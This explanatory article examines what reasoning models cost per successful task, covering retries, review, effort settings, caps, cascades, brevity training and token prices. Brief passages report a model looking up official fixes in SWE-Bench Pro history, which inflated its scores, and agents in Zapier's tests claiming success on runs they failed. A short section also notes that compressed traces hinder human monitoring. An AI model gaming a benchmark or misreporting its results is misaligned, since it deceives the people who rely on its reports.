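The example below uses invented figures for two models. A review takes five minutes of an employee who costs $60 an hour, or $5.

| | Cheaper model | More expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost per attempt | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| Success rate | 60% | 80% |
| Attempts per successful task | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| Model cost per successful task | $0.17 | $1.25 |
| Review cost per successful task | $8.33 | $6.25 |
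| Total | $8.50 | $7.50 |

On model cost alone, the cheaper model costs less than a seventh as much as the more expensive one. With review included, the more expensive model costs a dollar less, because it produces fewer failures for someone to read. The two cost the same when a review costs $2.60, which is just over two and a half minutes of the employee's time. By this formula, Terra and Fable break even in Moon's test at a review cost of $2.67.

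If a program can do the review, the result reverses. With an automatic test that costs one cent, a successful task costs 18 cents on the cheaper model and $1.26 on the more expensive one. So a team can often afford a weak model and many attempts if its work has good automatic tests, but usually not if it relies on people to check everything.

Some companies have an employee repair a failed result instead of asking the model again. The cost per task is then c + v + (1 − p)h, where h is the cost of a repair. At $20 per repair, the cheaper model comes to $13.10 per task and the more expensive one to $10.00. Reviewers also miss things. If they detect a share d of the failures, and each one they miss costs L, the formula becomes:

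cost per task = c + v + (1 − p) × (d × h + (1 − d) × L)

If reviewers catch 90% of failures and each missed failure causes $200 of damage, the totals are $20.30 and $13.60. Missed failures add more to the weaker model's total.

Extra requests within a single attempt can also cancel the saving from cheaper ones. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, looked at agent tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort setting. With reasoning off, Luna averaged 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and each task cost 4.6 times as much. Each call needed fewer output tokens without reasoning, but the agent took so many more steps that the cost of rereading the history outweighed the saving.

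Sun and colleagues also measured what retries cost when a reliable check exists. They ran eight models at their lowest reasoning effort, retried only the failed tasks at the highest effort, and counted the cost of both attempts. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out in a command-line environment, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 88.6% of the time this way, compared with 83.0% when it always used the highest effort, and the cost was 17.4% lower. Four of the eight models cost more with retries than without. Some of the improvement in success rate is expected, because failed tasks got a second attempt and the benchmark's own grader identified the failures. A business would need a check of similar quality, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that many don't have one.

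They also priced the user's time at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour. For GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost at every setting they tested. Compared with always using xhigh effort, retrying only after failures cut the provider's bill by 4.8% and the total cost, including waiting, by 19.5%. The figures that include waiting assume that the user does nothing else while the agent works. For someone who starts a task and goes to a meeting, waiting costs almost nothing.

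### When retries repeat the same mistake

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) define a model's cost-of-pass on a problem as its expected cost per attempt divided by its chance of solving the problem. If that chance is zero, the cost-of-pass is infinite. They therefore include a human expert among the options and call the lowest cost-of-pass for each problem the frontier cost-of-pass.

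When a human expert has to solve the problems a model can't, a model with cheap tokens can cost more overall. On the 2024 AIME, a customer with access to the small model Llama 3.1 8B and an expert would have paid $15.33 per problem on average, compared with $2.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini and an expert, because Llama left many problems to the expert. On adding two-digit numbers, where almost any model succeeds, Llama cost $0.00005 per problem and OpenAI's o1 cost $0.019, nearly 400 times as much.

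Erol and colleagues also tested whether extra checking lowered the cost per correct answer in models without built-in reasoning. Taking a vote among three or four attempts did not lower the frontier cost on any of six sets of problems. Having the model revise its own answer lowered it on two, by 25% on graduate science questions and by 7% on a test of social bias. The models date from 2024, so the sizes of these gains are of little use now. The arithmetic still applies, because four attempts cost four times as much and the success rate has to quadruple to keep the cost per correct answer the same.

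Zellinger and Thomson object to the division's assumption that every retry has the same, independent chance of success. A 60% success rate can mean that the model solves each task 60% of the time, or that it solves 60% of the tasks every time and the others never. Retries eventually finish every task in the first case, but in the second they don't help, and a person has to do the remaining 40%.

Real models are somewhere in between. In Moon's test with the effort setting left out, Sonnet 5 gave 13 wrong answers. Five were identical answers to problem 11, where further retries would probably have produced the same mistake. The other eight came from four problems that Sonnet also solved at least once in five tries, so a retry would have been useful there.

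The objection is weaker against the definition that Erol and colleagues give, which applies to one problem at a time and passes hopeless problems to the expert. It is strong against dividing a model's cost per attempt by its average benchmark accuracy to predict the cost of retries. In the invented example, the cheaper model's $8.50 per successful task holds only if retrying eventually solves every task. If 40% of tasks never succeed, a single attempt, followed by a $20 repair when it fails, costs $13.10 on average, and extra attempts only add to that. A company could find out whether retries help by running a few dozen failed tasks a second and third time.

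### OpenAI's scorecard

Companies that sell models have taken up the same measure. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), published on July 17, is a guide for finance chiefs on judging whether AI spending pays off. It recommends dividing the full cost of a piece of work, including employees' time, review, retries and rework, by the number of tasks that met the required standard. It advises teams to start with a single workflow and define what "done" means there, such as a code change that passes its tests or a customer issue resolved. Teams then sort the results into those ready to use, those needing correction, and those needing a person to step in and finish the work.

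OpenAI's formula covers more of the cost than cost-of-pass does, since cost-of-pass counts only the money spent on the model unless an expert takes over. Cost-of-pass better accounts for tasks that the model cannot do at all. Neither includes the damage from unnoticed errors, which Zellinger and Thomson's price of an error does cover.

| | What it counts as cost | What it does with failures | What a user has to know |
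|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-of-pass | Tokens, or an expert's fee | Retries, or passes the problem to an expert | The success rate on each problem |
| OpenAI's scorecard | Tokens, employee time, review, rework | Adds their cost to the total | Which results met the standard |
| Price of an error | Tokens, waiting, errors, refusals | Charges a fixed amount for each | What an error costs |

OpenAI has an interest in this argument because its flagship models have high prices per token, and an expensive model can look cheap when judged by cost per successful task. OpenAI also uses the scorecard to promote GPT-5.6, which it had released a week earlier. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7% on a set of long programming tasks, against 69.9% for Claude Fable 5, at an estimated API cost 36.2% lower. Those figures imply a cost per solved task about 39% lower than Fable's. But the comparison covers only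 the API cost, not the review and employee time that OpenAI tells its customers to count.

The seller's interest doesn't make the formula wrong. Independent researchers arrived at similar formulas earlier, and it can also favour cheap models, as in the example with automatic tests. But a customer should be wary of relying on the seller's success rates, because a difference of a few percentage points can decide which model is cheaper per successful task.

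### Work that has no answer key

The strongest objection to cost per successful task is that it can't be calculated for much valuable work, because there is no clear way to tell whether the task succeeded. Two competent managers may disagree about whether a market analysis is good enough, and its faults may not show up for months. Du and colleagues limited their benchmark to tasks with checkable answers for this reason.

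Even a formal test can count a looked-up answer as a success. Sun and colleagues found that SWE-Bench Pro, a popular set of programming tasks, came with each project's full history, which could include the official repair. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up that repair on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. If spending per task had stayed the same, this drop would have raised the measured cost per success by 31%.

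For some open-ended work, a company can measure how long it takes to make a result usable instead of judging whether the result is a success. Suppose an employee spends 50 minutes correcting a draft report from a cheap model and 40 minutes correcting one from an expensive model. At $60 an hour, the expensive model's draft is worth up to $10 more. This measure misses faults that the employee never notices, and it favors drafts that look finished.

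If a company does need a success rate, it can check whether a different standard would change its choice of model. Take the two invented models again, with a $5 review. A strict manager accepts 50% of the cheaper model's results and 70% of the more expensive one's, so a successful task costs $10.20 with the cheaper model and $8.57 with the other. A lenient manager accepts 75% and 85%, and the costs are $6.80 and $7.06. The more expensive model is the better buy only under the strict standard. In a case like this, the company has to agree on a standard before it compares prices. Zellinger and Thomson recommend a similar exercise for the price of an error, and found that the best model often stayed the same over a wide range of assumptions.

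Under OpenAI's three-group system, a result with an unnoticed fault goes into the "ready to use" group. The agent's own report is not a reliable check, since agents in Zapier's tests claimed success in most of the runs they failed. A second person can recheck a random sample of the accepted results. If that person finds faults in five out of 50, about 10% of the supposed successes were failures, with a plausible range of 3% to 22%. A successful task that seemed to cost $7.50 then cost about $8.33, not counting any damage the faulty results had already done.

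## Ways of spending fewer reasoning tokens

Batching and better kernels make each token cheaper, while other methods reduce how many tokens the model writes. Customers can ask for less reasoning, system builders can choose which requests get reasoning, and model developers can train models to need less of it. Using fewer tokens lowers the cost per successful task only if the model still gets the tasks right.

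### What the customer can set

Lowering the effort setting is the simplest method. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the setting affects everything Claude writes, including its tool calls, which become fewer and shorter at lower levels. In an agent loop, this saves money on output and also on later input, because the model has less of its own text and fewer tool results to reread. On Claude Fable 5.2, however, effort barely changes the length of the visible answer, so a customer who wants a shorter reply has to ask for one in the prompt.

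Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 has most of its capability at high effort, and that max often adds only a little over xhigh. Going lower carries more risk. When the agent's prompt is long, low effort makes Claude Haiku 5.5 more likely to stop early or skip steps that catch mistakes, such as searches and checks.

The same level can also mean different things on different models. Anthropic recalibrated the levels on Sonnet 5.5 and advises customers to test them all again. Defaults differ too. Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a business that upgrades without specifying a level moves from high to medium. Prompting the model to think less is even less reliable, because the result depends on the wording. Anthropic warns that it may reduce quality and recommends lowering the effort setting first.

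#### From fixed budgets to adaptive reasoning

Earlier models let customers specify a number of reasoning tokens. Google's *Gemini thinking* gives a range of 0 to 24,576 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and says the model may use more or fewer than the number set. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* likewise describes its budget as a target. It suggests starting near the minimum of 1,024 tokens for simple tasks and at 16,000 or more for complex ones.

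Both companies have since moved away from these budgets. Google introduced thinking levels with Gemini 3 (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*). The compatibility table in Anthropic's *Thinking* lists fixed budgets as deprecated on Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.7 and all the Claude 5 models reject them. Current models adjust whether and how long they reason to suit each request, and the effort setting makes them reason more or less.

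Anthropic recommends adaptive reasoning for workloads that mix trivial and complex requests. Suppose 900 of 1,000 requests need 500 reasoning tokens each and the other 100 need 15,000 each. A model that correctly judged how much reasoning each request needed would write 1.95 million reasoning tokens in total. A fixed budget of 1,950 tokens per request would allow the same total, but it would give the hard requests about an eighth of what they need.

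The disadvantage is that the customer depends on the model's judgement, which can be poor. Haiku 5.5, for example, produced long traces on Kelly and colleagues' very simple questions.

#### Changing effort in mid-conversation

A user may ask an assistant to find a difficult fault and then to rename a file. The second request needs much less reasoning, but changing the effort setting changes the start of the prompt, so the provider has to process the whole history again. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, a 77,000-token history costs 3 cents to read from the cache and 62 cents as new input. Lowering the effort would have to save about 14,600 reasoning tokens to make up the difference.

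GPT-6 lets developers change the effort level during a conversation by leaving the original setting alone and adding a `configuration_update` item before the next user message. According to OpenAI, the new level applies until another update replaces it, and the earlier text stays in the cache. Anthropic's current models similarly let developers attach an effort level to a single message.

In OpenAI's version, the effort field in each response still shows the original setting, so a cost log that relies on it will record spending under the wrong effort level.

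#### What a hard cap does

The effort setting influences the length of a response but doesn't limit it. To set a hard limit, the customer has to cap output tokens, and the cap covers both the reasoning and the visible answer. Generation stops as soon as the model reaches the cap. If the model is still reasoning at that point, the customer pays for the input and the reasoning but receives no answer.

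A cap on response length cuts off answers to the hardest questions first. Zeng and colleagues tested several large models with responses limited to about 2,000 tokens. On the AIME, Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, averaged 2,048 tokens and got none of the problems right, evidently because it hit the limit on every one. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 2,020 tokens and got 10% right. On an easier set of maths problems, Kimi K2 averaged 1,342 tokens and got 63.4% right.

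Caps can also raise the bill. Suppose that 90 of 100 requests need 4,000 output tokens and ten need 20,000, at $40 per million:

| | Output tokens | Cost | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 560,000 | $22.40 | 100 |
| Cap of 8,000 | 440,000 | $17.60 | 90 |
| Cap of 8,000, then failures run again without it | 640,000 | $25.60 | 100 |

The cap saves 21% if the business can do without the ten answers, and costs 14% more if it can't. Caps work better when they are set far above normal use, as protection against a runaway response. For agentic coding on Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic recommends a cap of 128,000 tokens, the most the model can write.

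In an agent loop, the cap applies to each request separately. Thirty calls with a cap of 16,000 tokens could still produce 480,000 output tokens, or $19.20 at the same price. Anthropic has two controls for the whole loop. *Task budgets* describes an advisory budget, in beta on Fable 5 and some other models, that covers reasoning, tool calls, tool results and output. The model sees a running countdown and can use it to finish in an orderly way. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) shows how to set an enforced maximum cost for an agent's session, which pauses when it reaches the limit. The customer can then raise the limit to continue, whereas a capped response has to start again.

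### Routing and cascades

A company that builds a system on top of these models can reserve the expensive ones for the requests that need them. A router picks a model or effort setting before any model answers. A cascade sends every request to a cheap model, checks the answer, and passes the request to a strong model only if the answer fails the check.

Cascades became well known through FrugalGPT, a 2023 system from Stanford researchers. A small model scored each answer from a cheaper model, and the score determined whether the system accepted the answer or sent the question to a more expensive model. On tasks such as classifying news headlines, FrugalGPT matched GPT-4 at up to 98% lower cost. The 2026 retry experiment by Sun and colleagues, described earlier, was a cascade between effort settings, and it raised the cost for half of the models.

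The condition for saving money is simple. Let c be the cheap model's cost per request, C the strong model's cost, and e the share of requests that the cascade escalates:

c + e × C < C, which means e < 1 − c ÷ C

In Moon's test on the 2026 AIME, GPT-5.6 Terra cost 2.3 cents per question and Claude Fable 5 cost 21.6 cents. A cascade from Terra to Fable would therefore cost less than using Fable for every question if it escalated fewer than 89% of them. The table shows what a cascade would have achieved on the 30 questions with different ways of detecting Terra's two mistakes.

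| Method | Questions escalated | Cost per question | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra alone | 0 | $0.023 | 28 |
| Cascade with a check that catches half the errors and wrongly flags 10% of right answers | 3.8 | $0.051 | 29 |
| Cascade with a perfect check | 2 | $0.038 | 30 |
| Fable alone | – | $0.216 | 30 |

With a perfect check, the cascade costs 83% less than Fable and is just as accurate. It saves money only if the check costs less than about 18 cents per question, so an automatic test would preserve the saving but a $5 human review would not. Without any check, the cascade is the same as using Terra alone.

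Escalated questions are also likely to be expensive. If both had cost as much as Fable's most expensive call, $1.99, the cascade would have averaged 16 cents per question, still less than Fable's average but with a much smaller saving. On escalated questions, the user also waits for two models instead of one.

The formula uses the cost per request, and the list price can be a misleading guide to it. On Chen and colleagues' tasks, a cascade that tried Gemini 3 Flash before GPT-5.2 would have cost more than using GPT-5.2 alone, even if it never escalated a request.

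A router generates only one answer per question, but it has to estimate difficulty from the question alone. This is easy when the type of task shows how much reasoning is needed. Google suggests that fact retrieval and classification, such as deciding whether an email asks for a meeting, may need no reasoning at all, and recommends a high reasoning setting for competition maths and complex programming. Estimating difficulty is much harder within a single type of task, because a short question can need a lot of reasoning. If a router sends a hard question to a weak model, nobody notices the mistake until someone checks the answer.

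Switching models in the middle of a conversation can also lose earlier reasoning. OpenAI's models can reuse it only within the same family, and the API removes it if the developer moves to a less capable model but keeps it if they move up within the family. For a long task, it may therefore be cheaper to stay on one model and vary the reasoning effort than to switch to a smaller model for the easy parts.

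### Reusing methods that worked before

A reasoning model normally works out its approach to each problem from nothing, even if it solved a similar one a minute earlier. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, store the approach and reuse it. Their method needs no access to the model's weights:

1. A model solves a large collection of problems, and a program records whether each answer was right.
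2. A second model condenses each trace into a short card with five fields: when the method applies, what to do, what to avoid, what to check, and where it can go wrong. Failed attempts produce cards too, with the mistake and its correction.
3. When a new question arrives, a search finds the most relevant card or cards and puts them in the prompt, with an instruction to ignore any that don't apply.

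For maths, Zhao and colleagues built cards from 93,000 problems and tested them on 10,000 others, adding one card to each prompt. For programming, they added five per prompt and tested on 1,000 problems. The table gives their results for three of the models, including ByteDance's Doubao Seed.

| Model and task | Accuracy without cards | Accuracy with cards | Change in output tokens | Change in cost |
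|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, maths | 94.8% | 95.5% | −18.5% | −17.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 Pro, maths | 95.1% | 94.9% | −59.1% | −53.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, maths | 93.7% | 93.7% | −22.4% | −16.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, programming | 72.0% | 71.7% | −15.5% | −14.8% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, programming | 63.6% | 64.4% | −10.3% | −6.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, programming | 54.2% | 58.3% | +1.9% | +4.8% |

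Costs fall by less than tokens because the cards add to the input.

The cards may not be the only cause of the maths results. The default maths prompt for Doubao also included an instruction to stay under a token budget, and the one for GPT-OSS limited each step to five words. In a separate maths test on Doubao Seed 2.0, adding a card left the average output unchanged at 2,240 tokens and lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 95.5%. The programming prompts contained no instruction to be brief, so the programming savings of up to 15.5% are probably a better measure of the cards' own effect.

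The library also has to be large and relevant. On a fixed set of 500 maths questions, GPT-OSS got 90.6% right without cards, 85.2% with a library of 2,500 cards and 91.2% with the full 93,000. Zhao and colleagues also tried cards from a separate collection of contest problems on 120 questions from recent competitions. Across five models, the average change in cost ranged from a 15.7% fall to a 9.0% rise, and accuracy changed by no more than two points.

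Building the library also uses tokens. At Doubao's average of 3,453 tokens per maths problem, solving 93,000 problems takes about 321 million tokens. At a saving of 2,042 tokens per question, a company would have to answer about 157,000 questions to recover them, not counting the tokens used for the summaries. A company that already has a large store of past traces would avoid most of this token use.

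### Stopping when the answer has settled

Anyone who runs a model on their own servers can also stop its reasoning early. A typical program pauses the model at intervals, makes it give a trial answer, and ends the reasoning if the model is confident enough in that answer or has repeated it several times. Each trial answer uses a few tokens.

Two experiments described earlier show the limits of early stopping. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer saved roughly 30% of its tokens but lowered its accuracy by nearly four points. In Caldarella and colleagues' tests, early stopping saved steps but did not reduce the number of right answers lost.

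Zeng and colleagues report a far worse result for DEER, a 2025 method that stops once the model is confident in a trial answer. On Qwen3-0.6B, DEER cut the average response from 5,890 tokens to 1,891, and accuracy fell from 40.7% to 16.0%. But DEER scored zero on two of the four problem sets, where the unmodified model scored 39.8% and 36.6%. These zeros look more like a fault in how the test ran or graded DEER than a real loss of ability, so the overall accuracy drop is weak evidence against early stopping in general.

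### Training a model to be brief

Developers can make brevity part of the reward. The simplest version, described earlier, subtracts a small penalty for every token, so it penalizes the tokens in a check that catches an error as much as those in the fifth repetition of a sum. Zeng and colleagues propose TokenProbe, which tries to penalize only the tokens that contribute little.

It starts from how probable the model itself considered each token it wrote. For every token in a response:

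token score = (log probability of the token − average for the response) ÷ standard deviation for the response

A positive score means that the model was more confident than usual at that point. Zeng and colleagues scored each "wait" in one trace. The one at token 54 scored +0.47 and led the model to identify its misreading of the question. The one at token 1,273 scored −4.13, and the model then spent about 700 tokens rechecking a step it had already confirmed.

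The training procedure adds three steps to the GRPO method that DeepSeek used for R1:

1. It finds the short stretches of text, about ten tokens long, with the highest total scores and marks their tokens as core.
2. It sets a length budget L for the response, equal to the number of core tokens times a factor that shrinks as training goes on.
3. If the answer is right, it adjusts the advantage of each token in a response of length T:

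core token: new advantage = advantage + β × α × token score

other token: new advantage = advantage − β × λ × max(0, T − L) ÷ T

α sets the bonus for core tokens, λ sets the penalty for the rest, and β scales both. With λ = 0.08, a 4,000-token budget and a correct 6,000-token response, the penalty on each non-core token is 0.08 × 2,000 ÷ 6,000, or about 0.027, before β scales it. Wrong answers keep their ordinary advantage, because a bonus for confident passages would reinforce the reasoning that led to the mistake.

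These adjustments are small next to the advantage of +1.73 in the earlier GRPO example, so on hard problems correctness still matters far more than brevity. On a problem that the model always solves, the ordinary advantage is zero, and only the adjustment affects the model's training. The formula therefore rewards brevity most clearly on easy questions, where R1's reward provided no incentive for it.

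Zeng and colleagues also tested a variant that leaves the advantages unchanged. GRPO normally penalizes a model for drifting too far from a reference version of itself. The variant removes that penalty for the non-core tokens of overlong responses and makes those tokens less likely. The table gives the average length and accuracy over four sets of maths problems, with responses limited to 8,192 tokens.

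| Model | Before training | With the formula above | With the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5,890 tokens, 40.7% | 1,806 tokens, 36.3% | 2,023 tokens, 42.3% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 4,741 tokens, 59.6% | 1,993 tokens, 55.9% | 1,698 tokens, 56.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6,132 tokens, 62.4% | 2,026 tokens, 62.3% | 1,886 tokens, 61.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 5,515 tokens, 59.6% | 2,992 tokens, 62.6% | 2,919 tokens, 62.0% |
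| Qwen3-8B | 6,252 tokens, 61.9% | 2,313 tokens, 68.3% | 1,476 tokens, 62.7% |

Token use fell by 46% to 76%. Accuracy rose in five of the ten cases and fell in the other five, by 4.4 points at most. The savings also carried over to subjects outside the training data. On four sets of questions about law, science and general knowledge, the variant cut Qwen3-4B's token use from 4,401 to 935 and raised its accuracy by one point. The formula cut token use to 1,179 and lowered accuracy by about two points.

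For the smallest model, ordinary GRPO training is a fairer baseline, reaching 42.3% accuracy with 4,461 tokens. The variant matched that accuracy with less than half the tokens. The formula scored 2.4 to 6 points lower, depending on the settings.

#### Distillation and shortened traces

Distillation trains a small model to imitate the output of a larger one. The small model costs less per token, and if the training examples are concise, it may also learn to use fewer tokens. An obvious way to make concise examples is to delete the parts of long reasoning traces that look useless.

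Zeng and colleagues tried this and it failed, because useful self-corrections often have low token scores and the editing removes them along with the repetition. Deleting the "wait" passage from the courier example would make the trace jump from an average of 18 km/h to an answer of 16 with no reason for the change, and the student would learn to make such jumps. Kang and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem. Models that learned from traces cut off after the first answer did worse than models that learned from the longest traces.

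Too much pressure to shorten responses during reinforcement learning can also backfire. Zeng and colleagues describe runs in which the model began repeating itself, so its responses grew longer while its accuracy collapsed.

#### What OpenAI says about its own models

Commercial developers seem to train for brevity too. OpenAI states that it trained GPT-5.6 for "both task success and efficiency", so that the model takes a more direct path through a task, but it has not published the reward function. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models in several evaluations while using substantially fewer output tokens, and that its estimated cost per task was lower despite the higher price per token. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they are consistent with the test by Kelly and colleagues at Google, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than Gemini 4 Neon with about a fiftieth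 of the reasoning tokens.

#### Shorter traces and human readers

Compression may make reasoning harder for people to follow and monitor. A trace made of five-word notes leaves out the links between steps that a reader would need to find a mistake. Some researchers have the model reason in internal numbers instead of text, which would leave people nothing to read. Zeng and colleagues mention this approach among the alternatives to their own. Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic already see at most a summary of the trace, so the loss would mainly affect the companies' own staff and people who run open models.

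### Losses on rare hard problems

The main objection to all these methods is that benchmarks can hide the loss of accuracy, because most benchmark questions don't need the tokens that were cut. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 questions are hard, and shortening the reasoning lowers accuracy on those from 80% to 40%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. Cutting 3,000 tokens per question at $40 per million saves the company $120, but if each of the eight extra errors costs $20, it loses $160.

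Zhao and colleagues tested for this by sorting questions by how long the model had reasoned about them without help. They compared their cards with two prompts that force brevity: one makes the model estimate the fewest tokens it needs and stay under that number, and the other allows five words per step. On questions where GPT-OSS-120B had originally used more than 10,000 tokens, both prompts did worse than giving the model no help. With the cards, the model used about half as many tokens on hard questions, and its accuracy on the hardest rose from about 45% to about 80%.

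That last gain is probably exaggerated. A trace can be long because the question is hard or because the attempt went badly, and a second attempt will tend to go better whatever the method. The result for the two brevity prompts is more convincing because they had the same advantage and still did worse.

The TokenProbe results need a similar correction. Before training, Qwen3-4B averaged 7,683 tokens on AIME problems, close to the limit of 8,192, so many of its responses must have been cut off. It got 62.4% of maths problems right under that limit, compared with 77.1% in the test described earlier, which allowed longer responses. The two tests may have used different mixes of problems, but much of the accuracy that training appears to preserve was measured under a tight limit, and the original model might do much better than the trained one if it were allowed to finish.

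On the easiest set, where the limit mattered less, the variant lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 92.0% to 88.2%, increasing wrong answers from 40 to 59 out of 500.

The objection applies most strongly to methods that shorten every trace alike, such as caps and brevity prompts, and less to training that adjusts for problem difficulty. The Nanbeige model described earlier, which was trained with a weaker length penalty on hard problems, became briefer and more accurate at programming.

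A company can run the same kind of test on its own work. It would take the tenth of its questions with the longest traces, run both the current setup and the cheaper one on them, and compare the accuracy. The current setup has to be run again because otherwise only the cheaper one would get a second attempt at those questions. With 200 such questions, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% would be clear, but a fall to 75% could still be chance. A company that cares about a five-point fall would need well over a thousand questions.

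## Who pays for the extra tokens

Providers cut their prices repeatedly in 2026, but many companies' AI bills still went up. A common argument puts the blame on reasoning:

1. Reasoning raises the number of tokens a model uses on each task.
2. Prices per token fall too slowly to make up for this.
3. Better answers lead people to give the models more work.
4. Bills therefore rise.

The bill is the product of three numbers:

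bill = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

If the number of tokens per task grows faster than the price per token falls, a company pays more for the same work. If the company runs more tasks, its total bill can rise even while each task becomes cheaper, but it also gets more done.

### Tokens per task

Turning reasoning on multiplied output tokens by 4.5 for Qwen3-4B on maths problems and by 21 for a larger Qwen model on a task with short answers. Moving from chat to agents raises token counts further. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar writes that agents working through Codex account for 99.8% of the output tokens OpenAI uses internally each week.

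But a new generation of reasoning models need not use more tokens than the last. Friar cites a test on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3%. After engineers changed the software around the model to keep its earlier reasoning and manage its context better, the same model scored 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI chose this example to support its argument, and few customers will see savings that large.

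Anthropic similarly claimed, in the filing for its stock-market listing in October 2026, that Opus 5.5 lowered customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). That figure combines price and token use, so token use may have fallen by much less.

### Prices per token

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compiles 62 prices that providers charged between 2020 and 2026. The price of a million input tokens fell 600-fold, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Du sorted the models into three price tiers and estimated how long prices in each tier take to halve. The last two columns below apply those halving times to the two token multipliers above.

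| Tier, by input price per million | Time for prices to halve | Time to cancel a 4.5-fold rise in tokens | Time to cancel a 21-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| Middle, $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 3.4 years | 6.8 years |
| Flagship, over $5 | 3.59 years | 7.8 years | 15.8 years |

These are rough estimates. The flagship curve explains only 3% of the variation in prices, so it mainly shows that top prices have not declined steadily. The other two curves explain 19% and 31%. The tiers also overlap, because Du lists GPT-4 as a flagship model but also uses its $30 price as the starting point of the middle tier's decline.

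A bigger problem is that Du tracks input prices, but providers bill reasoning at the output price. GPT-4 launched in 2023 at $60 per million output tokens, according to *McKinsey* (Estrada, 2026), a report on a talk by two of the firm's partners. OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Since GPT-4, the input price has fallen by 73% and the output price by only a third. A 500-token answer from GPT-4 cost 3 cents, while an answer of the same length from Astra costs 22 cents if the model first uses 5,000 reasoning tokens. For buyers who always want the best model, prices have indeed fallen too slowly to offset the extra tokens.

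Prices for the cheapest models have fallen fast enough to offset the extra tokens. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on July 30, 2026, from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens, and its successor, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.50. At that price, 5,500 output tokens cost about 0.3 cents, a tenth of what the answer alone cost with GPT-4.

OpenAI's efficiency gains probably don't explain the whole cut. The two improvements it reported that month would together lower the cost of a token by about 30%, so the rest must have come from other savings or a lower margin. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a note for investors, argues that the lowest token prices are below the cost of serving the tokens and that private lenders fund the difference. If so, those prices may not last.

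#### The premium for reasoning models

The first reasoning models also cost more per token. Du measured this premium by dividing the input price of each quarter's reasoning model by the average for non-reasoning models:

| Quarter | Reasoning model | Input price per million | Average non-reasoning price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | o1-preview | $15.00 | $0.18 | 83.3 |
| Q4 2024 | o1 | $15.00 | $0.80 | 18.8 |
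| Q1 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | $0.55 | $1.07 | 0.51 |
| Q2 2025 | o3 | $10.00 | $0.43 | 23.4 |

R1 launched at 96% less than o1, and the premium for reasoning disappeared for a quarter. Du concludes that the premium had reflected market power rather than cost, because no company could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. This is plausible, since a reasoning token takes the same arithmetic as any other token from the same model, but the low price does not prove that DeepSeek made a profit.

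The size of the premium is also doubtful, because each ratio compares a single reasoning model with an average that includes very cheap small models. By this measure o1-preview cost 83 times the average, but it cost three times as much as GPT-4o, which launched at $5. The ratio's return to 23.4 in the second quarter of 2025 depends entirely on o3.

By late 2026, model price lists no longer included a separate charge for reasoning. Customers now pay for it through the number of tokens used. OpenAI charges business customers the same rate per token at every effort level but warns that higher effort can still raise the total cost.

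### What a fixed score costs

Unlike price per token, the cost of reaching a fixed score reflects whether a newer model needs fewer tokens or a cheaper model is now good enough. The best-known example uses ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's original set of abstract puzzles.

In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI benchmark. ARC Prize later listed the preview's cost as $200 per puzzle and the released version's as $0.50, but the released version scored only 60.8%. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* gives the mid-2025 results. For November 2025, Aigazine reports GPT-5.1's result, and *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports Gemini 3 Pro's.

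| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, low setting | Late 2024 | 75.7% | $27 or $200 |
| o3, high effort | 2025 | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| GPT-5 | Mid-2025 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| Grok 4 | Mid-2025 | About 68% | About $1 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 72.8% | $0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |

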